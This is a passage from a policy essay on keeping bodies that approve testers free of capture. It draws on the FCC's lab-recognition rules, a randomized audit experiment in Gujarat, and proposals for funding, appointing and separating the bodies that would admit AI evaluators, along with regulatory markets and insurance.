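In Compliance's *FCC Withdraws Recognition of Testing Lab Filing False Test Results* counted 23 completed or pending withdrawals of recognition. One involved SLG-CPC, a laboratory the FCC accused of submitting false results. That case is closer to Mozilla's against WoSign because it depended on the laboratory's conduct.

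### From owners to countries

In May 2026, the FCC published a second set of rules that gives priority to devices tested in "Trusted Test Labs" in the United States or in countries with which it has mutual recognition agreements (FCC (2026)). In the same decision, the FCC ordered a single list of all prohibited entities, which should make the ownership rule easier to follow (FCC).

On October 29 the FCC voted to stop recognizing any laboratory or certification body in a country that denies equal treatment to American ones. China is the most important of these countries. Neenan (2026) reported in *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* that the vote was unanimous. The ban takes effect in December 2028 and will apply regardless of who owns the laboratory.

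The FCC needs the two years to replace testing capacity in China. Carr said that laboratories in China tested 82 percent of electronics in 2025 and laboratories in the United States about 4 percent, according to ChinaTechNews' *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). Europe's experience with notified bodies suggests that even two years may be too short.

American laboratories will gain customers, and their trade association, the American Council of Independent Laboratories, had called the 10 percent threshold reasonable. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this shows only a motive for capture. The FCC first proposed an ownership limit in May 2024, under President Biden, so the idea predates the current administration.

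### Security test or political exclusion?

A government can reject a tester for good security reasons or use security as a pretext. Four questions help to tell the difference.

| | UL Solutions | Laboratories with Chinese state owners | All laboratories in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the tester know the criteria in advance? | Yes, but the FCC had already approved it under them | Yes | Yes |
| Did it get notice? | The public learned of the inquiry from a leaked document | About a month to reply | Two years |
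| What was the evidence? | Business ties to China | Ownership or control | Location |
| Could it contest the decision? | It left before there was one | Yes, before FCC staff and then the commissioners and courts | It can challenge the rule in court or move |

The ownership rule is the hardest to abuse, because its fixed threshold leaves officials little room to punish a laboratory they dislike or spare one they favor. The ban on "control" gives them more discretion, because it covers a power to direct the laboratory "whether or not exercised", including through informal arrangements. An official who wanted to exclude a particular laboratory would probably rely on this ban.

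The right to contest a decision is also limited. A laboratory can dispute a finding about who owns it, but the FCC accepts other agencies' judgments about which owners are dangerous. Courts, too, are reluctant to question national security judgments. In defending its rule, the FCC cited the TikTok case, in which the Supreme Court gave "substantial respect" to the government's predictions.

The ban on all Chinese laboratories is harder to defend as a security test. If China agreed to treat American laboratories equally, the stated ground for the ban would disappear, though the laboratories would be no safer. The ban therefore looks more like trade policy. Governments are entitled to bargain over trade, but a laboratory cannot regain eligibility by changing its owners or improving its work.

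The best security argument for a rule based on location came from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. It told the FCC that Chinese law can force companies to cooperate with state intelligence, so no company under Chinese jurisdiction can credibly show that it is independent. If that is right, ownership is too narrow a test, because an American-owned laboratory in Shenzhen faces the same law. It would also follow that equal treatment for American laboratories should not be enough to lift the ban.

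## Safeguards for the admitting body and the evidence for them

A fixed ownership limit makes it harder for officials to punish a tester they dislike, but it does not protect the officials from firms that fund them or politicians who can dismiss them. That requires other safeguards, and the evidence for them is uneven. The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed who chose, paid and checked pollution auditors.

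### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly outside audit. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board admits the auditors under rules that looked strict. Each four-person team had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could remove anyone who filed a false report. But factories chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

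Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. Their sample was all 473 eligible small and medium-sized plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 plants into a new system for two years and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

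1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

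Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of those plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59 percent were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

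Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings in the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors in the new system still recorded suspiciously many readings just under the limit, so some false reporting continued.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants in the new system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. Honest reports posed the greatest risk to these plants, because the board seldom closed a plant or cut off its power unless it was far over the limit. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also account for part of the average difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings,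 the estimated drop shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The most useful result for an admitting body is that audit firms working under both systems at once reported more honestly at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The firms held the same certification from the same board in both cases, so stricter admission cannot explain the difference.

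### What happened when the board took over

In the experiment, the researchers assigned the auditors and paid them with money raised for the study, so the results cannot show whether the board would have assigned auditors fairly or removed one with powerful friends. The study also tested the four parts together. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not introduce it at random. Two years may also be too short for auditors to find ways to corrupt the people who check them.

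The board's later record fills part of this gap. Its leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audit scheme, did not approve them until 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software has assigned auditors at random since March 2015, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials choose who audits a plant. Factories pay a fixed fee.

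The board had still not adopted the back-checks by 2019. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (3ie, 2019) reports that officials looked over the audit reports themselves but sent nobody to repeat the readings. A former official said the board had started with the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie, which funded the original study, thought the reason might be a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. If the auditors did block the back-checks, they captured the board on the safeguard that mattered most to them. Nobody has published evidence that they did, and a lack of staff would explain the delay just as well.

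Manufacturers once asked Gujarat's High Court to abolish the audits because the board never used the reports. The court pressed the board to use them, saying in 2010 that the data must not "collect dust in the archives", according to a teaching case from the Harvard Kennedy School (2016). An admitting body can neglect its powers for years without anyone bribing or threatening it, so someone outside it needs the authority to make it act.

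### Appointments, terms and recusal

The Gujarat reforms changed the auditors' incentives, while most of the safeguards below concern those of the admitting body. Each safeguard has a typical way of failing.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered terms and shared appointment | One politician replacing the whole leadership | Power to dismiss members at will |
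| Levy on developers | Losing income by removing a tester | A budget cut |
| Cooling-off periods and recusal | Hopes of a job, or ties to an applicant | Too few experts without ties |
| Separate assignment and payment | Developers choosing lenient testers | One superior in charge of every office |
| Repeat testing | Listed testers doing poor work unnoticed | Lack of staff or access |
| Published reasons and appeals | Private favors and reprisals | Long delays, or excessive secrecy |
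| Admission for a defined kind of work | Testers working beyond their skill | Categories that suit only one firm |
| More than one list | One body's mistake or grudge | Applicants picking the most lenient list |

On a five-member board with five-year terms, one of which ends each year, a new governor needs three years to appoint a majority. Sharing the appointments with the legislature slows this further. But staggered terms offer little protection if someone can end them early, as the turnover at the PCAOB showed.

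The Supreme Court's rulings limit how far Congress can protect federal officials from dismissal, but a state or a private body has more freedom to protect its own. One private example is Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust that employs the board's members, and separate trustees must agree before a member's contract ends early. Meta can still decline to add money later, so the trust protects individual members better than it protects the board.

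These arrangements also protect bad members. A board with staggered terms takes years to recover from a poor set of appointments, and shared appointment powers can leave seats empty while politicians argue.

A cooling-off period that bars officials from working for a listed tester for a year after they leave gives them less to gain from doing it a favor. The KPMG leak is the obvious argument for such a rule, though a waiting period would not have physically stopped anyone from copying a confidential list. The study of American bank supervisors by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues does not support the rule either.

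A year away from the field is a long time in AI, where developers release new models every few months, and many good candidates would refuse a post that carried such a ban. The body could pay people during the waiting period, but that would use money it needs for inspections.

Recusal is less restrictive, because an official with a conflict only has to stay out of the decisions that the conflict affects. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators should step aside if they or their immediate family own shares in the company under evaluation. An admitting body could apply the same rule to its own staff. Past employment is harder to handle. If three members of a five-person panel once worked for the same developer, recusal leaves two people to decide any case in which that developer has a stake.

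### A body with a $2 million budget

In this invented example, an admitting body has a yearly budget of $2 million and ten employees, each of whom costs $200,000. It has found that one listed firm falsified results, and it must decide whether to remove the firm.

| Where the money comes from | Loss from removing the firm | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fees from 20 listed firms | $100,000 | 5 percent |
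| Fees in proportion to turnover, where the firm has 40 percent of the total | $800,000 | 40 percent |
| A compulsory levy on developers | Nothing | 0 percent |
| The same levy, after the legislature cuts the budget by 40 percent | $800,000 | 40 percent |

With equal fees, the body loses $100,000, half the cost of one employee, and can recover it by raising the other 19 firms' fees from $100,000 to about $105,300. With fees based on turnover, it loses enough to pay four employees. Turnover-based fees therefore make the body most dependent on the firm whose misconduct could do the most damage, even though charging large firms more seems fair.

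Some of that loss would be temporary. If the law requires developers to buy evaluations, the removed firm's clients will move to other listed firms, whose turnover will rise along with the fees they pay the body. The body could recover most of the $800,000 in a year or two if it survives that long, so a reserve fund would help a fee-funded body a great deal.

Under the levy, removing a firm from the list does not reduce the body's income, since developers owe the money whichever firms are on it. But the legislature could still cut the body's budget if an influential developer complained about the removal of a firm it liked. With a 40 percent cut, the body would lose the same four employees, and it could not replace the money by finding new clients elsewhere. If the director expects a cut, the firm may stay on the list without the legislature voting.

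Lawmakers could write the levy's formula into law and let the body keep the proceeds without yearly approval. They would then have to pass a new law to punish the body, but they would also find it harder to restrain a wasteful one, which was a complaint about the PCAOB. As a compromise, they could approve budgets for three or four years at a time, so that no budget vote closely follows an unpopular decision.

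A levy also leaves the body dependent on the industry as a whole, because its income shrinks if developers persuade lawmakers to narrow the scheme to fewer of them. Every source of money brings some pressure, but a levy is better than charging testers fees, and much better than selling them partner tiers, because no single payer can withdraw its share after a decision it dislikes.

### Separating the jobs

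If one organization writes the criteria, admits testers, assigns their work and pays them, anyone who captures it controls all four functions. India's national environmental audit rules of August 2025 come fairly close to this arrangement. They set up one agency to certify and register environmental auditors, monitor their performance and arrange their training (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). A committee under a senior environment ministry official guides the agency, which can suspend or cancel an auditor's certification (LatestLY, *Government Issues Environment Audit Rules 2025, New Body to Certify, Monitor Auditors*). Industries may also hire these auditors to check their own compliance (Mongabay India, *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, 2025). The article *The Environment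 Audit Rules, 2025* (Law and Other Things) argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

The most detailed plan for dividing these jobs in AI is the one that Kalkar and colleagues published in November 2026. Legislators would decide which uses of AI need an IVO, and a standards body would write the minimum requirements. A designation body would admit IVOs and would not evaluate AI itself. An evaluation would then run as follows:

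1. Companies pay a compulsory fee in advance into a common fund.
2. IVOs bid for the work by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
3. The fund's administrator has a committee choose among the qualified bidders. The company may object to the choice only over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.
4. If the company refuses to provide information, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.
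5. The fund pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages of the work, whatever it finds.
6. The designation body reviews the quality of some finished evaluations, and the results influence who gets future work.

Part of the fund would pay for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original IVO could veto. Another part would help new IVOs get started, which should make it harder for incumbents to keep the work to themselves.

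The plan applies the main lesson of Gujarat, since the company under evaluation neither picks the evaluator nor pays it directly, but nobody has tried it. Its four authors all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and work in AI evaluation, so they or their colleagues might benefit from a compulsory fund that pays evaluators. This possible conflict of interest is a reason to examine the plan closely, not to dismiss it.

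Its weak point is the location of the fund. For efficiency, the administrator would operate under the designation body, although with separate governance. IVOs and companies could not help govern it, and outsiders would audit its accounts every year. Members of the committee that assigns the work would serve fixed terms and have to disclose conflicts of interest. These measures protect well against developers and IVOs, but much less against pressure from within the designation body or from the politicians above it.

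That pressure could work in at least two ways. First, the designation body could punish an IVO without removing it. A few harsh quality reviews would reduce the IVO's assignments, and because the fund would be the main source of compulsory work, the IVO could go out of business while still on the list. The arbitrator could not help, because it would hear only disputes between IVOs and companies. Second, the fund needs enough IVOs to complete all the evaluations the law requires. If the designation body found serious faults in a large IVO, the administrator would have good reason to ask for a delay, and both would work for an employer that wanted to avoid a backlog.

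Placing the fund outside the designation body would reduce both risks. The earlier proposal in Tech Policy Press would have an independent nonprofit run the fund and choose the assessors. The two organizations would then have to exchange confidential information about conflicts and the quality of past work, and each would need its own board and staff. If the designation body kept the fund, an IVO should at least be able to appeal quality reviews, as well as removals, to someone outside both.

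Two separate organizations could still answer to the same politicians. Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve the fund's budget and fees, as the SEC does for the PCAOB. That would limit waste but recreate the problem in the last row of the table above. The PCAOB is also an imperfect model because its levy pays for overseeing auditors, while companies still hire and pay the auditors. Gujarat's software is a closer precedent for assigning testers.

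### Repeat tests, reasons and rival lists

Back-checks let an admitting body judge its testers by their work. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that auditors in the old system became more accurate after a back-check, even though they faced no penalty. This suggests that a body may need to repeat only a few evaluations to make testers more accurate, as long as they cannot predict which ones it will choose.

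AI models are in one respect easier to retest than factory emissions, which change from day to day, because a developer can store the exact version that the first evaluator examined. The second evaluator may still honestly reach a different conclusion, since much of the work involves judgment. The admitting body would need expensive staff who could tell honest disagreement from negligence. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in places as large as the United States or the EU could need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI effectively. If Gujarat could not organize repeat readings of smoke and wastewater within several years, a legislature should not assume that a new AI office will find the money later. The legislature could reserve a fixed share of the budget for retesting from the start.

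Publishing the reasons for admissions, refusals and removals is much cheaper. Public logs and open discussion did a great deal to keep browser makers honest about certificate authorities, and publicity helped to end the sale of partner tiers in the Pentagon's scheme. Published reasons also give rejected applicants specific grounds for appeal. The main drawback is that appeals can delay removals. A tester that falsified results could keep working for months while it appealed, and a body with few lawyers might decide not to remove anyone who could afford to fight. The body could avoid the first problem by suspending new assignments during the appeal and setting a deadline for the decision. It would also have to keep some reasons partly secret to avoid revealing a model's weaknesses.

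A body that admits firms for defined kinds of work can withdraw approval for a firm's biological tests if it doubts them and leave the firm's cybersecurity approval in place, which is easier than removing the whole firm. Categories also helped in Gujarat, where the engineering colleges that carried out the back-checks were certified for the most polluting factories and so could never compete for work at the plants they were checking. An AI body could likewise ask evaluators from one category to review work in a neighboring one, if they had the skills.

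Narrow categories can also shut out competitors. If a body recognizes 12 kinds of AI evaluation and only one firm qualifies for some of them, the body would find it hard to remove that firm. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting several small organizations qualify together, with one of them accountable for the result. This should help newcomers that are excellent at one thing.

The value of a second list depends on whether a tester needs to be on both. If it needs only one, the trade-off is the same as with competing accreditation bodies. If it needs both, as certificate authorities in effect do, leniency at one body does less harm, but either body can destroy a tester's business by excluding it. A legislature mainly worried about political interference should accept either list, and one mainly worried about weak testers should require both. Joint assessments like those the EU uses for medical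 devices offer some of the same protection with a single list, since outsiders see the evidence before the body decides.

### Regulatory markets

Some proposals would give private organizations more power than an IVO has. In a "regulatory market", the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, which can write detailed rules, monitor compliance and penalize violations. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that legislatures cannot turn their aims into technical rules fast enough, while industry standards bodies make value judgments that should belong to the public. They propose that elected governments choose the goals and competing private regulators invent better ways to meet them.

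An admitting body still decides who gets a license, but it judges applicants by results instead of methods. A private regulator of self-driving cars, for example, would have to show that its clients kept accidents reasonably low. Clear results would make it hard for the body to license a weak regulator as a favor or reject a good one. Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to operate in many countries with a license from each, so no single government could put a capable regulator out of business.

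The obvious objection is that companies would shop for a lenient regulator. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises it against IVOs generally, and studies of credit ratings suggest that competition can make the problem worse. Hadfield and Clark reply that governments would audit the regulators and set rules to protect the integrity of the market. That is a reasonable answer for car accidents or fraudulent payments, which happen often enough to count, but a poor one for catastrophes, because a regulator that ignored the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack could have a perfect record for years before one happened. The government would therefore have to examine the regulator's methods, which would take the technical staff that the plan was supposed to make unnecessary.

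Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market, but some of the model's other supporters have similar doubts about competition. AI Frontiers describes how Fathom turned a related idea by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for lesser harms. It accepts that a competitive market suits the voluntary part more naturally.

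### Insurance instead of a list

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would examine a developer before setting a price and would pay for some of the harm if it misjudged the risk, whereas a rating agency or an IVO that makes the same mistake may lose only its reputation. The Institute for Law and AI adds that insurers profit when customers become safer after buying a policy, which is why car insurers have supported safety training and headlight research.

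If the law required AI developers to carry insurance, the state would no longer need a list of approved evaluators, because each insurer would decide whose tests to trust. The state would still have to decide which insurers and policies satisfied the law. Developers could lobby over how much coverage to require, but they would find it harder to get a favorite evaluator approved, because an insurer would be risking its own money on that evaluator's work.

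Insurers may not know enough to do this well. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safety controls exist. It also points out that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a way to verify customers' security. The argument mainly concerns businesses that use AI. A developer that could not operate without insurance would have to show its insurer more. But insurers would probably hire the same few evaluators that developers use now, and might want someone to certify those evaluators.

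Many insurers would also prefer not to cover AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. New standard forms that exclude AI from policies took effect in January 2026, although Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re now offer some coverage through Google's cloud business (Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*). If no insurer would cover a leading developer, the government would have to stop the developer's work or waive the requirement, and it would face enormous pressure to waive it.

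Some of the people who recommend insurance have a stake in it. Brundage and colleagues want government contracts to require leading developers to have explicit coverage for AI risks. Two of the coauthors work at the AI Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business. The company and Fathom both help fund AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage founded (Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026)). One of the two coauthors, Cristian Trout, also wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which states that the company did not fund the research.

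The hardest problem is the size of the possible losses. An insurer can lose no more than its capital, so it has no financial reason to care how far a disaster's losses exceed that amount. In an earlier paper, Trout (2024) proposed that the government cover the largest risks and charge each developer according to the danger it poses. Officials would then set each developer's price, and developers would lobby for lower ones. Trout concedes that a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe either.
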